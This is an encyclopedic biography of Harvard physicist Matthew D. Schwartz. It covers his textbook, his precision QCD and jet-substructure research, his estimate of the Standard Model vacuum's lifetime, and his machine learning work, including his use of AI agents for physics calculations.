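# Matthew D. Schwartz: particle physicist and advocate of machine learning in science

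## Who is Matthew Schwartz, and what has his career been?

Matthew Dean Schwartz (born 1976) is a theoretical physicist and professor at Harvard University. He works on quantum field theory, the mathematical framework physicists use to predict how elementary particles interact, and its implications for experiments that collide particles. He wrote the graduate textbook *Quantum Field Theory and the Standard Model* (2014) and is a founding member of the NSF Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI) in the Boston area.

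People outside physics began to hear of Schwartz in 2026. In *Vibe Physics*, an essay on the website of the AI company Anthropic, he described guiding Claude, the company's language model, through a real calculation in particle theory. He had a paper in two weeks, while such work usually takes a year. In October, *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) described BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that he has taken to specialists in fields as far from his own as ecology. A month later the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans interviewed theorists about their use of AI agents, which are language models that issue commands, read the results and decide what to do next, in a loop. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) writes that one physicist in Texas keeps his agents running around the clock and that Schwartz uses them "even more aggressively".

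For the experiment with Claude, Schwartz picked a problem that, after more than twenty years in the field, he was confident he could solve himself.

### The physics in brief

Schwartz likes to open his Harvard course on quantum field theory by flipping the light switch. He points out that the students know plenty of classical and quantum physics but still cannot explain where the light comes from. Ordinary quantum mechanics deals with a fixed number of particles, but a lamp gives off photons, the particles of light, that did not exist a moment earlier. Quantum field theory treats every particle as an excitation of a field that fills space, somewhat as a musical note is an excitation of a string, so particles can appear and disappear as energy moves in and out of the fields.

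The Standard Model is the quantum field theory of all known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Turner explains in *The standard model for beginners* that all ordinary matter consists of two families of these particles, quarks and leptons. Quarks are found inside protons and neutrons, and the most familiar lepton is the electron. Quantum chromodynamics, or QCD, is the part of the Standard Model that describes quarks, gluons and the strong force. Gluons carry this force, which binds quarks together and holds atomic nuclei together.

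A collider accelerates beams of particles and crashes them together inside a detector. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, mostly collides protons. Its predecessor in the same tunnel, LEP, collided electrons with their antimatter partners, positrons. An energetic quark or gluon produced in a collision radiates more quarks and gluons. These combine into ordinary particles, which the detector records as a narrow spray called a jet. Physicists have to work backward from the jet to learn what happened in the collision, and much of Schwartz's research concerns how to do that.

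### Education and posts

Schwartz studied mathematics and biophysics at the University of Pennsylvania and left in 1998 with a bachelor's degree and a master's in mathematics, according to an undated departmental announcement, Harvard University's *Matthew Schwartz promoted to Full Professor*. He received his doctorate from Princeton in 2003. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Matthew Dean Schwartz* lists his dissertation as "Effective field theories for gravity" and his adviser as Lisa Randall. An effective field theory is a simplified theory that keeps only what matters at a given range of energies, and he also uses the idea in his later work on collisions. In the preface to his textbook, Schwartz names Randall, Nima Arkani-Hamed and Howard Georgi as the three people who most shaped his approach to physics, and writes that he learned from them, among other things, "to beware of smoke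 and mirrors in theoretical physics."

Schwartz then held postdoctoral posts at Berkeley and Johns Hopkins. Harvard University gives no dates for either, but both fall in the five years between his doctorate and 2008, when he joined Harvard as an assistant professor.

In 2010 he won an Early Career Award from the US Department of Energy, a grant for young scientists, for a project called "Understanding Jets at the Large Hadron Collider". The timing was good because the LHC had just begun to produce jets in much greater numbers than any earlier machine. Schwartz recalls in the department's retrospective on the grant, *Matthew Schwartz* (2019), that the money also supported graduate students and postdocs. The award is the best-documented honor of his career, because the account comes from the department that gave it. Harvard's announcement of his promotion and his faculty page list no prizes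 or fellowships.

Schwartz also joined ATLAS, one of the two large experiments at the LHC, as a short-term associate so that he could work on its data with methods based on his own theoretical ideas. Theorists more often leave that work to experimenters. Harvard University mentions that he "even joined" the experiment but doesn't give a date.

Schwartz was probably promoted to full professor with tenure between December 2014 and September 2019. Hollik (2014), reviewing his book *Quantum Field Theory and the Standard Model* for *Physics Today* in December 2014, still described him as an associate professor. By September 2019, the Department of Energy was describing him as a professor. It is less clear when he became an associate professor.

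He still holds that chair. According to his Harvard University faculty page, *Matthew D. Schwartz*, he works on quantum field theory, particle physics and machine learning, and now leads efforts to use AI to assist and eventually automate scientific discovery.

Schwartz has also spent a good deal of his career teaching. Besides graduate courses on field theory, he has taught a sophomore course on waves, with lectures on music, color and antennas, and an undergraduate course on statistical mechanics, the physics of heat and of large numbers of particles. He says in *Teaching* that he likes to write detailed notes for each course, and he has put both undergraduate sets online. His notes on quantum field theory grew into his textbook.

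### The textbook

*Quantum Field Theory and the Standard Model* grew out of a Harvard course that was famous before Schwartz took it over. Sidney Coleman, a theorist renowned for his lectures, had taught it for about thirty years. Schwartz says his version differs from Coleman's, and from most others, in its "tight focus on connection to experiment". Students from both Harvard and MIT take it, despite what Harvard University calls his "reputation for giving hard homework and even harder exams". Their questions helped shape the book, especially the first three parts, and several of his students and teaching assistants helped him turn the lecture notes into a book.

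In the preface, Schwartz writes that quantum field theory has produced the closest agreement between prediction and measurement in the history of science, and yet "the subject is a mess. Its foundations are flimsy". He concludes that the theory belongs to physics rather than to mathematics or philosophy, and that students should learn it as a set of tools for using measured numbers to predict other measurable numbers. He declines to treat Lorentz invariance, the basic symmetry of Einstein's special relativity, as an axiom, because he thinks it premature to lay down axioms for a theory that physicists are still working out.

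The book has 36 chapters in five parts, and the order roughly follows the history of the subject:

1. *Field theory* (chapters 1 to 7) opens with the light that hot objects give off, the problem behind the light switch. It ends with the Feynman rules, a recipe for turning diagrams of particles meeting and parting into formulas.
2. *Quantum electrodynamics* (chapters 8 to 14) covers the theory of electrons and light.
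3. *Renormalization* (chapters 15 to 24) deals with the infinities that turn up when theorists calculate quantum corrections. Renormalization removes them by rewriting the calculation in terms of quantities that experimenters have measured. The first example is the Casimir effect, a tiny attraction between two metal plates in empty space.
4. *The Standard Model* (chapters 25 to 32) adds the weak and strong forces and the Higgs mechanism, through which elementary particles acquire mass.
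5. *Advanced topics* (chapters 33 to 36) ends with a chapter on jets and effective field theory, the area of much of Schwartz's own research.

Schwartz's textbook introduces renormalization early enough for a first course to reach it. The first semester at Harvard runs through chapter 22, which he admits is rather intense. He surveyed his students, including those who had room for only one semester, and reports that they were all glad he had included renormalization.

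Schwartz also proves many important results more than once. He derives the Feynman rules in five ways. The quickest uses the path integral, which adds up contributions from every possible history of a field. This method is the furthest from the quantum mechanics students already know, so he works through slower, more familiar ones first. Hollik singles out one of these as helpful for teaching. Schwartz explains the spin-statistics theorem, the reason two electrons can never share a state while any number of photons can, in four ways.

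For almost twenty years before this book, the standard reference was *An Introduction to Quantum Field Theory* (1995) by Michael Peskin and Daniel Schroeder. Schwartz leans on it openly. He calls its fifth chapter "nearly perfect" and models his own thirteenth on it, and he says that the vast majority of his text rephrases results from earlier books. Hollik judges the two works similar in themes and presentation and suggests that Schwartz's may count as the successor, with more detail and a broader introduction. He also lists what Schwartz covers and Peskin and Schroeder do not:

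- **Spinor-helicity methods** are a notation suited to massless particles such as gluons. They can shrink a very long calculation to a few lines.
- **Heavy-quark effective theory** treats a heavy quark as an almost motionless source of the strong force, which makes the particles that contain it much easier to describe.
- **Soft-collinear effective theory** keeps only the particles that fly along together inside a jet and the low-energy radiation around them. Theorists use it for precise predictions about jets.

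Hollik also credits Schwartz with a modern view of non-renormalizable theories, which need infinitely many measured inputs to remove every infinity. Physicists once regarded these theories as useless, but in the modern view they make good predictions at low energies, where all but a few of the inputs have a negligible effect. Gravity is the most important example, and Schwartz gives it its own section.

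Part of the difference is due to age. Theorists developed soft-collinear effective theory around 2000, and CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, so no book from 1995 could have covered either.

Hollik complains that Schwartz is lax about upper and lower Lorentz indices, the small labels that mark the components of quantities in relativity. Their position affects signs, and Hollik finds that the laxness sometimes causes confusion. He also objects to Schwartz's treatment of precision tests of the Standard Model. Theorists calculate in successive approximations, ordered by the number of closed loops in the Feynman diagrams. Schwartz's discussion stops at one loop, which Hollik says leaves the misleading impression that one loop is enough to match the data, when theorists had spent two decades on important calculations beyond it. Hollik specializes in precision calculations,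 and his objection is a serious one for a book that so strongly emphasizes the link to experiment. He still recommends the book to beginners and as a reference for lecturers and researchers.

Other praise comes from Harvard University's *Reviews*, a page on the book's own website, so it deserves less weight. Two of the physicists quoted there, Georgi and Arkani-Hamed, are among the three whom Schwartz credits with forming his approach, and Georgi is also a Harvard colleague. Peskin's endorsement is more telling because he co-wrote the book that Schwartz's competes with. He writes that Schwartz "has rethought the whole presentation of the subject". Mark Wise of Caltech says that a field theory text becomes a classic about once in a generation, counts Peskin and Schroeder's as one, and would not be surprised if Schwartz's became another.

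Cambridge University Press published the book in 2014. The copyright page reads "First published 2014", and the press's bookshop lists the hardback under March 6 of that year. Schwartz's Harvard faculty page also gives 2014, but a shorter Harvard University profile, *Prof. Matthew Schwartz*, gives 2013. The earlier date may come from advance listings, since the French bookseller Lavoisier lists the book under December 2013. Schwartz signed the preface in November 2013.

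The same Harvard University profile describes the book as a standard text in field theory courses worldwide, and the Aspen Center for Physics' *Matthew Schwartz* calls it a best seller. Both are promotional biographies, and neither gives a sales figure or a count of courses. The number of printings is better evidence of how widely the book is used. A second printing came out in July 2014 and a third in January 2015, according to the book's news page, Harvard University's *News*. The library of BRAC University in Bangladesh has a copy from the eighth printing, dated 2017. Eight printings in about four years suggest steady demand for an 863-page graduate text, although the size of each is not public. The book has since reached a ninth printing, as Schwartz notes on its website, *Quantum Field Theory and Standard Model*. All printings from the fifth, in June 2016, onward are identical, and his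 final corrections went into the 2021 electronic edition.

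## What has he contributed to particle physics?

Schwartz has used effective field theory more than any other tool, applying it first to gravity and then to the jets that colliders produce. His best-known result outside collider physics is an estimate of how long the universe's present vacuum will last. That estimate also depends on working out which terms in a calculation are large and which are safe to drop.

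### A graviton with mass

In general relativity the graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity, has no mass. Theorists who gave it a small mass ran into problems. The mass term had to take one particular form, named after Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli. Worse, the theory disagreed with general relativity however small the mass was. *Effective Field Theory for Massive Gravitons and Gravity in Theory Space*, which Schwartz wrote with Arkani-Hamed and Georgi while still a doctoral student, traced these problems to a single cause.

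A mass term breaks the central symmetry of general relativity, the freedom to relabel points in spacetime. The three restored it by adding fields that transform in a way that cancels the mass term's effect on the symmetry. They call the restored symmetry "a complete fake" because a suitable choice of coordinates removes the extra fields, but it is still useful. A massless graviton can vibrate in two independent ways and a massive one in five, and the extra fields supply the other three. At energies far above the graviton's mass, these fields behave like separate particles, so it is easy to see which one causes problems.

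The culprit is a single field, $\phi$. Most fields have a kinetic term, which sets how much energy it takes to make them vary. This one has none of its own and picks up only a feeble one by mixing with the ordinary graviton. It is therefore very easy to disturb, and its interactions with itself are strong. For a graviton of mass $m_g$, they get out of control at an energy of about

$$\Lambda \sim (m_g^4 M_{\rm Pl})^{1/5},$$

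where $M_{\rm Pl}$ is the Planck scale, about $10^{19}$ GeV, at which quantum effects in ordinary gravity become strong. (A GeV, or billion electronvolts, is roughly the energy locked up in a proton's mass.) Beyond $\Lambda$ each further correction is as large as the one before, and the theory stops being predictive. Massive force carriers such as the W boson suggest a much higher limit, about $\sqrt{m_g M_{\rm Pl}}$.

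If the graviton has a mass of $10^{-33}$ electronvolts, its force reaches about as far as the observable universe. High energies correspond to short distances, so the higher limit would let the theory work down to less than a tenth of a millimeter. But the real limit, given by the formula above, means the theory fails below about 100 billion kilometers, more than twenty times the distance from the Sun to Neptune. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues found that well-chosen extra interactions can raise this limit to $(m_g^2 M_{\rm Pl})^{1/3}$, which brings the distance down to about 1,000 kilometers.

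The same field explains the conflict with Einstein's theory of gravity. It pulls on matter with the full strength of gravity no matter how small $m_g$ is, but it doesn't pull on light, so matter and light respond to gravity in the wrong proportion. Some physicists had doubted that theories of massive gravity were consistent at all, but Schwartz and his two coauthors showed that, despite these problems, such theories make sense over a definite range of energies.

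### Precision QCD

Theorists usually calculate the outcome of a collision as a series in powers of the strong coupling, $\alpha_s$, which measures the strength of the strong force and is about 0.118 at LEP's energies. Each term should be much smaller than the one before, but near the edge of many distributions it isn't.

Thrust, a measure of how pencil-like a collision is, shows the problem well. To find it, one adds up how much of each particle's momentum lies along some axis, picks the axis that makes the sum largest, and divides by the total:

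$$T = \frac{\text{largest possible } \sum |p_\parallel|}{\sum |p|},$$

where $p$ is a particle's momentum and $p_\parallel$ the part of it along the axis. Two perfectly thin jets flying apart give $T = 1$, and $\tau = 1 - T$ is the distance from that limit. In Becher and Schwartz (2008), in *A precise determination of alpha_s from LEP thrust data*, the fraction of collisions that fall within a distance $\tau$ of the limit depends on the logarithm $L = \ln(1/\tau)$ and begins

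$$R = 1 - \frac{4\alpha_s}{3\pi}L^2 + \frac{2\alpha_s}{\pi}L + \dots$$

At $\tau = 0.01$, with $\alpha_s = 0.118$, the first logarithmic term is −1.06, which on its own would make the predicted fraction of collisions negative. The second logarithm brings the total correction to −0.72, still too large to be the first in a series of shrinking corrections. The next order adds a term in $\alpha_s^2L^4$, and the pattern continues at every higher order.

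The logarithms appear because quarks readily emit gluons that have little energy or travel almost parallel to them. They also reflect the fact that a collision involves several energy scales, while an ordinary calculation uses only one. At LEP's main collision energy, 91 GeV, a collision with $\tau = 0.01$ involves jets with masses of around 9 GeV and low-energy radiation at around 0.9 GeV.

Soft-collinear effective theory separates the scales. Its factorization theorem for thrust has, schematically, the form

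$$\text{rate} = H \times J \times J \times S,$$

where $H$ describes the creation of the quark and antiquark, each $J$ describes one jet, and $S$ describes the low-energy radiation. Theorists calculate each piece at its own natural energy, where no logarithm is large. They then solve equations for how each piece changes with energy and use the solutions to bring all of them to a common scale. The solutions contain the dangerous logarithms to every order in $\alpha_s$. This is resummation.

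Earlier resummations of thrust had captured the two most important sets of logarithms, and Becher and Schwartz added two more. They joined the result to an ordinary calculation that other theorists had finished only the year before, and fitted it to data from ALEPH and OPAL, two of the LEP experiments. They found

$$\alpha_s = 0.1172 \pm 0.0010 \pm 0.0008 \pm 0.0012 \pm 0.0012.$$

The errors come, in order, from statistics, the measurement itself, the way quarks and gluons turn into ordinary particles, and uncalculated higher orders. Added in quadrature, they total about 0.0021. An earlier fit that used the new fixed-order calculation without this resummation gave 0.1240 ± 0.0033, with 0.0029 of the error due to uncalculated orders. Resummation cut that part of the error by more than half and brought the result into line with the world average.

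Schwartz and David E. Kaplan soon used the method to look for signs of unknown particles that feel the strong force, comparing LEP data with precise predictions. They showed that the gluino, a hypothetical partner of the gluon, must weigh at least 54 GeV if it exists, according to Schwartz's research page at Harvard University. The previous limit that didn't depend on a particular model was 6.2 GeV. Later, Schwartz and Ilya Feige proved a general factorization theorem that holds to all orders, which gave the splitting itself a more rigorous basis.

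Heavy jet mass, found by dividing each collision into two halves and taking the mass of the heavier one, has been harder to work with than thrust. In *Resummation of heavy jet mass and comparison to LEP data* (2010), Schwartz and Yang-Ting Chien used it to obtain a value of 0.1220 ± 0.0031 for the strong coupling constant, somewhat above the thrust value. They also concluded that the standard simulations couldn't be trusted to correct for the formation of ordinary particles at this level of precision, and left open whether effective field theory could do better.

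He returned to the question fifteen years later with a group that included André Hoang and Iain Stewart. Benitez, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *A Precise Determination of $\alpha_s$ from the Heavy Jet Mass Distribution*, gathered 700 data points from six experiments, at energies from 35 to 207 GeV, and obtained

$$\alpha_s = 0.1148^{+0.0015}_{-0.0022}.$$

The paper makes a persuasive case for resummation. Fits to 525 and 306 data points give nearly the same coupling when resummation is included. Without it, the coupling drifts steadily as the fit leaves out more of the data near the two-jet limit, so the choice of where to start the fit largely determines the result.

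Benitez and colleagues also resummed a second set of logarithms, at the far end of the distribution, where three equal jets produce a feature called a Sudakov shoulder. The data showed only after this resummation that the formation of ordinary particles shifts this end of the distribution toward smaller masses, as some theorists had predicted. Schwartz later chose the Sudakov shoulder in a related measure, the C-parameter, for his experiment with Claude.

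The new value agrees with recent ones from thrust. It is 1.8 standard deviations below the world average, which is too small a difference to call a conflict. The largest source of error is still the formation of ordinary particles, which theorists must fit to data because they cannot calculate it from first principles.

### Looking inside jets

A more practical problem at the LHC was identifying fast-moving top quarks. The top, the heaviest known elementary particle, almost always decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W often decays into two lighter quarks. If the top is moving slowly, the detector records these three quarks as separate jets, but if it is moving fast, they fly forward close together and their jets can overlap.

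The decay products of a particle with mass $m$ spread over an angle of about $2m/p_T$, where $p_T$ is its transverse momentum, the part at right angles to the beams. A top quark weighs about 173 GeV, so at 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) the angle is

$$\frac{2 \times 173}{1000} \approx 0.35 \text{ radians},$$

or about 20 degrees. LHC experiments commonly collect particles within 0.4 of a jet's center, so all three quarks can end up in a single jet. Searches for new heavy particles often need to find exactly these tops, as Kasieczka (2018), in *Boosted Top Tagging Method Overview*, points out, and the LHC makes ordinary quark and gluon jets in far greater numbers.

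Schwartz, Kaplan, Keith Rehermann and Brock Tweedie described a way to tell top-quark jets from ordinary jets in *Top-tagging* (2008). Their method gathers particles into one wide jet, then undoes the grouping step by step to look for three hard cores, a procedure summarized in *Hadronic $b^\prime$ search at the LHC with top and W taggers* (2014). The cores together should have about the mass of a top quark, and two of them about the mass of a W. A last test checks that the angles fit the way a W from a top quark decays. An ordinary jet rarely passes because it usually has one hard core surrounded by softer radiation.

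At a transverse momentum of about 1 TeV, the tagger rejects around 99 percent of ordinary jets and keeps up to 40 percent of top jets. An earlier method kept 45 percent of top jets but let through one ordinary jet in 20, five times as many. Although the new tagger loses more than half the tops, it makes them 40 times more common relative to the background. In a search for pairs of tops, tagging both can improve the signal-to-background ratio by a factor of 1,600.

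These estimates came from simulation, because the LHC had not yet begun colliding particles. Stronger evidence came when CMS, one of its two large general-purpose experiments, used the tagger in searches for new particles that decay to top pairs. Schwartz's Harvard page describes it as the first practical method for finding top jets at colliders like the LHC, though the group had extended a technique that other physicists had just developed for Higgs bosons.

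Schwartz and Jason Gallicchio next studied color flow. Color is the strong force's version of electric charge, and it links particles into pairs or chains. A Higgs boson has no color, so when it decays into two quarks, they are linked to each other. Two quarks from a gluon are usually linked to the remains of the colliding protons. Extra radiation tends to fall between linked partners, so a jet leans slightly toward its partner. Gallicchio and Schwartz defined a quantity called pull that measures the direction of this lean. Physicists at the Tevatron, an older collider near Chicago, later measured pull in collisions that produced top quarks.

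The two also made a broad study of how to tell quark jets from gluon jets. Gluons carry more color than quarks and radiate more, so their jets tend to be wider and contain more particles. The two kinds of jet overlap so much that no single measurement separates them cleanly, which made the problem well suited to neural networks. Schwartz later applied them to it. He also helped show that the electric charges of the particles in a jet can distinguish up quarks from down quarks, although only on average over many jets.

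His own department at Harvard University credits him with a leading part in making jet substructure "an essential component of the LHC program". The use of his methods by three experiments supports this claim. CMS adopted the top tagger, D0 at the Tevatron measured pull, and ATLAS studied his ideas about quark and gluon jets.

### How long will the vacuum last?

The Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their masses, has a nonzero value throughout empty space. Measurements of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that a much larger value would have lower energy. If so, the present vacuum is metastable. It can last an extremely long time, but somewhere the field will eventually tunnel through the energy barrier and form a bubble of the new vacuum. According to Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024), the bubble would grow at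 nearly the speed of light, and atoms inside it would collapse.

The rate depends mainly on $\lambda$, the strength with which the Higgs field interacts with itself. This changes with energy and, on the measurements of the time, reaches a lowest value of −0.0138 at about $3 \times 10^{17}$ GeV. The chance of forming a bubble contains the factor

$$e^{-8\pi^2/(3|\lambda|)} \approx 10^{-826}.$$

Small changes in $\lambda$ matter enormously. If its lowest value were −0.1, the vacuum would last about $10^{-20}$ seconds.

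Most of the difficulty came from the formula's other factors. Schwartz's group had already objected to the usual derivation of the tunneling rate, which takes the imaginary part of a quantity that is plainly real. *Direct Approach to Quantum Tunneling* (Andreassen, Farhi and colleagues, including Schwartz, 2016) started instead from the probability of finding the system on the far side of the barrier. *Scale-invariant instantons and the complete lifetime of the standard model* (Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz, 2018) then addressed the lifetime of the vacuum itself.

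They found two related infinities in earlier work. The Higgs mass is negligible at the energies that matter here, so to a first approximation the equations contain no preferred length. Bubbles of every size are then equally easy to form, and adding up all the sizes gives an infinite rate. The second infinity arises in doing that sum, because the factor that converts small distortions of a bubble into changes of its size is itself infinite. Other physicists had cut the infinities off by hand and kept only the most likely size, which Andreassen and colleagues call "a bit cavalier."

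Quantum corrections set a preferred size, but the first correction, with one loop, leaves the sum infinite. The second makes it finite but is larger than the first, and the third is larger still. From the fourth on, the corrections are about as large as the third, but the three physicists added up the whole series exactly. They also showed that the infinite conversion factor had a matching infinity elsewhere in the formula, which had gone unnoticed, and they rewrote the problem so that both became finite. A similar infinity involving the W and Z bosons came from an unsuitable choice of gauge, a mathematical convention that should not affect physical results.

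The latest lifetime figure in *Scale Invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* (2017) is $10^{161}$ years, with a 68 percent range from $10^{102}$ to $10^{321}$. It appears in a revised version from May 2018. The version published in *Physical Review D* in March 2018 gives $10^{139}$ years, and Schwartz's Harvard University page gives $10^{167}$.

Both versions use the same measured inputs, but the revision's factors for the W and Z bosons make the decay rate about 90 powers of ten smaller. The lifetime depends on the fourth root of the rate, so it grows by about 22 powers of ten. According to the revision's acknowledgments, a colleague, Y. Shoji, checked the first version and suggested corrections, which may have led to the change. The revision's online abstract and the Harvard department's news item, *The Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, still give the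 old number. The research page gives no source for $10^{167}$, which may reflect later measurements or be a mistake. That figure is well within the range of uncertainty, but $10^{161}$ is the one backed by a published calculation.

The revised calculation probably still needs a small correction. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) reports that earlier work had counted some vibrations of the W and Z fields too many times. Correcting this changes their contribution by 6 percent and shortens the lifetime slightly. Quanta Magazine reports a drop from $10^{794}$ to $10^{790}$ years, but those figures are the wait for one bubble to form in a fixed volume of space, so they aren't comparable with Schwartz's.

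A bigger doubt is whether the vacuum is metastable at all. In 2018, Andreassen and colleagues excluded a perfectly stable vacuum at about 2.5 standard deviations, using a top quark mass of 173.1 GeV. More recent measurements have weakened that result. With a mass of 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) concludes that stability remains possible. The answer depends on which measurement of the top quark one uses, according to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026). A strong coupling as low as the value from heavy jet mass would make the vacuum less stable. All these estimates assume that no undiscovered particles or effects of gravity affect the vacuum's stability at energies far beyond the reach of any collider.

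### Formal work

Schwartz has also worked on the foundations of the theory. The S-matrix is the full set of quantum amplitudes for one group of particles to turn into another. Its usual definition fails for massless particles such as photons, because their influence never fully dies away with distance. With Hofie Hannesdottir, he used factorization to propose a definition that stays finite. They then worked with Andrew McLeod and Cristian Vergu on the Landau bootstrap, which constrains an amplitude using the places where it can become singular, without calculating it directly. Harvard University also lists a 2024 paper that Schwartz wrote with Arindam Bhattacharya, Jordan Cotler and Aurélien Dersy on renormalons, a form of runaway growth in the terms of a quantum series. Renormalons also have practical consequences, since the heavy jet mass fit had to cancel the leading one to get a stable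 value for the strong coupling.

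## How did he come to machine learning, and what did he do with it?

Schwartz came to machine learning through a problem he already knew well, telling quark jets from gluon jets. Physicists do this by combining several measurements. In 2010 and 2011 he gave talks on statistical methods for combining them, according to *Research*, his own list of projects and lectures. Those methods could only use measures physicists had already thought of. In 2016 he and two colleagues at MIT tested whether a neural network could do better with nearly raw data.

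### What a neural network does

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. It turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as the probability that a jet came from a quark. The formula consists of layers of simple units. A unit with inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ typically computes

$$\max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b),$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the adjustable numbers, and passes the result to the next layer.

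The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the network usually does well on new examples too. Nobody chooses the final weights, and there are too many to make sense of one by one. That is why people worry about interpretability, the extent to which they can understand how an AI system reaches its output.

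### Jets as color pictures

In *Deep learning in color* (2016), Komiske, Metodiev and Schwartz represented jets as color images. Other physicists had already made black-and-white ones, in which the brightness of each pixel is the transverse momentum that reaches one small patch of the detector. In the color images, which are 33 by 33 pixels, red is the transverse momentum of charged particles, green is that of neutral particles, and blue is the number of charged particles.

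They used a convolutional network, a type designed for images. It slides small grids of weights across the picture, so it can detect the same pattern wherever it appears. They trained it on simulated jets because in real data nobody can see whether a quark or a gluon started a given jet. For each of four ranges of transverse momentum, from about 100 to 1,000 GeV, they generated 100,000 jets of each kind with a standard program called Pythia and kept a tenth for testing. They repeated this for two of the ranges with another program, Herwig.

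The table gives the share of gluon jets that each method wrongly accepts when it keeps half of the quark jets, so lower is better.

| Method | 1,000 GeV, Pythia | 1,000 GeV, Herwig | 200 GeV, Pythia | 200 GeV, Herwig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with color | 3.4% | 18.6% | 4.6% | 16.5% |
| Network without color | 4.0% | 22.2% | 4.8% | 16.4% |
| Five hand-designed measures combined | 5.2% | 21.0% | 5.2% | 16.4% |
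| Best single measure | 5.7% | 20.4% | 6.1% | 17.4% |

At 1,000 GeV, the color network lets through about a third fewer gluons simulated with Pythia than the combined measures do. With Herwig, the reduction is about a tenth, and the network achieves it only with color. At 200 GeV, the network has a small advantage in one program and none in the other.

The choice of simulation matters much more than the choice of method. At 1,000 GeV the color network accepts more than five times as many gluon jets in Herwig as in Pythia, and real data tend to fall between the two. Komiske and colleagues set this problem aside to "pretend that we live in the future", when simulations will match the data. But they found that a network trained on Pythia jets sorted Herwig jets about as well as one trained on Herwig. This suggests that the network hadn't just learned the quirks of one program, though it doesn't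 rule out errors that both programs share.

They also tested whether the network had learned what physicists already knew. One of the best hand-designed measures is the smallest number of pixels that hold 95 percent of a jet's transverse momentum. Physicists introduced a similar measure in 1991, and it outperformed the neural networks of the time. Adding the pixel count as an input to the black-and-white network barely helped, so the network had probably learned much the same information on its own. Adding the number of charged particles helped modestly at high energies.

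Schwartz later used networks to estimate the electric charge of jets and to remove pileup, the debris from other proton collisions at the same moment. He also worked on training with mixed samples, in which nobody knows the identity of any single jet but one sample contains more quark jets than the other. Experimenters can collect such samples from real collisions, so the method relies less on simulation.

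### A network that physicists can read

A physicist may learn nothing about jets from a network that sorts them well. Schwartz and three colleagues designed JUNIPR, a network whose output has a physical meaning (Andreassen, Feige and colleagues, 2018). It trains on unlabeled jets and learns how probable each possible jet is.

A standard algorithm first merges the particles of a jet two at a time until only one is left. Read backward, this gives a tree in which one particle splits into two, one of those splits again, and so on until every particle in the jet has appeared. At each step the network gives the probability that the splitting continues, that a particular particle splits next, and that it divides its energy in a particular way and at particular angles. Multiplying everything together gives the probability of the whole jet:

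$$P_{\rm jet} = \Big[\prod_{\rm steps} P_{\rm continue} \times P_{\rm which} \times P_{\rm how}\Big] \times P_{\rm stop}.$$

The network also carries 100 numbers from step to step as a memory of the rest of the jet. The design takes advantage of factorization, since QCD predicts that a jet develops approximately through a series of similar splittings.

The group trained JUNIPR on half a million simulated quark jets, which took about four days. To test whether it could tell two kinds of jet apart, they trained one copy on quark jets and another on jets from Z bosons, then compared the probabilities the two copies gave for each new jet. All the jets had masses within half a GeV of the Z boson's, so mass could not be used to distinguish them. JUNIPR did clearly better than a combination of two standard measures. Andreassen and colleagues call this a toy problem and say the two measures were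 not the best available.

Because the probability is a product, a physicist can see how much each splitting contributed to the classification. In one quark jet, the first splitting alone favored a quark over a Z by a factor of about 5,000, since the two quarks from a Z usually share the energy more evenly. The later splittings together contributed about as much. In a Z jet, useful evidence came from radiation that one quark emitted toward the other, the effect that Schwartz and Gallicchio had designed pull to measure.

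The tree does not record what really happened inside the jet. A different merging algorithm would produce different splittings with different probabilities, although the total probability should in principle stay the same. The output is readable because the group built it around a picture that physicists already use.

### From data to formulas

Schwartz helped found IAIFI, a Boston-area institute that brings physicists and AI researchers together with funding from the US National Science Foundation. The MIT particle theorist Jesse Thaler became its first director in 2020, according to MIT Technology Review's *Jesse Thaler*. Thaler and Schwartz had worked together on jet substructure in 2012.

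With the institute's support, Schwartz turned from collision data to formulas. Calculations in particle physics often end in long sums of polylogarithms, a family of functions that extends the ordinary logarithm. The dilogarithm, for $x$ between −1 and 1, is

$$\mathrm{Li}_2(x) = x + \frac{x^2}{4} + \frac{x^3}{9} + \frac{x^4}{16} + \dots$$

A long sum of these functions may equal something much shorter, but to find it a physicist has to apply the right identities in the right order. One of them, called reflection, is

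$$\mathrm{Li}_2(x) + \mathrm{Li}_2(1-x) = \frac{\pi^2}{6} - \ln x \,\ln(1-x).$$

At $x = 1/2$, both terms on the left are 0.58224, so they add up to 1.16448. The right side is 1.64493 − 0.48045 = 1.16448. Ordinary logarithms can replace the two dilogarithms wherever both appear with the same coefficient.

Other identities make an expression longer before it gets shorter. Duplication turns one dilogarithm into two, which may later cancel against other terms. Dersy, Schwartz and Zhang (2022), in *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning*, compare this to a sacrifice in chess. They had no general method for finding the shortest form, so they created training examples by writing down short expressions and scrambling them with known identities. They then trained a network to reverse the scrambling.

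They first treated the task as a game. At each move the program chose an identity to apply, and earned a point whenever the number of dilogarithms reached a new low. They trained it on 13,500 expressions that all reduce to zero if ordinary logarithms and constants are ignored. The best version solved 89 percent of 1,500 new expressions, while random moves solved 13 percent. An ordinary search program solved slightly more, 91 percent, but tried about twice as many steps.

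They then treated simplification as translation, using a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. It takes in the long expression and predicts the short one. After training on about 2.5 million pairs, it was right 91 percent of the time on a harder set of problems that did not all reduce to zero.

The most useful version worked with the symbol, a condensed form of a polylogarithmic expression. The symbol is easy to compute and simplify, but turning it back into an ordinary formula takes guesswork. At the level of dilogarithms, the transformer found a formula for 91 percent of expressions when given five guesses and 82 percent when given one. A conventional program the three wrote for comparison solved 59 percent. At the next two levels of difficulty, where they had no conventional program, the transformer solved 88 and 89 percent with five guesses.

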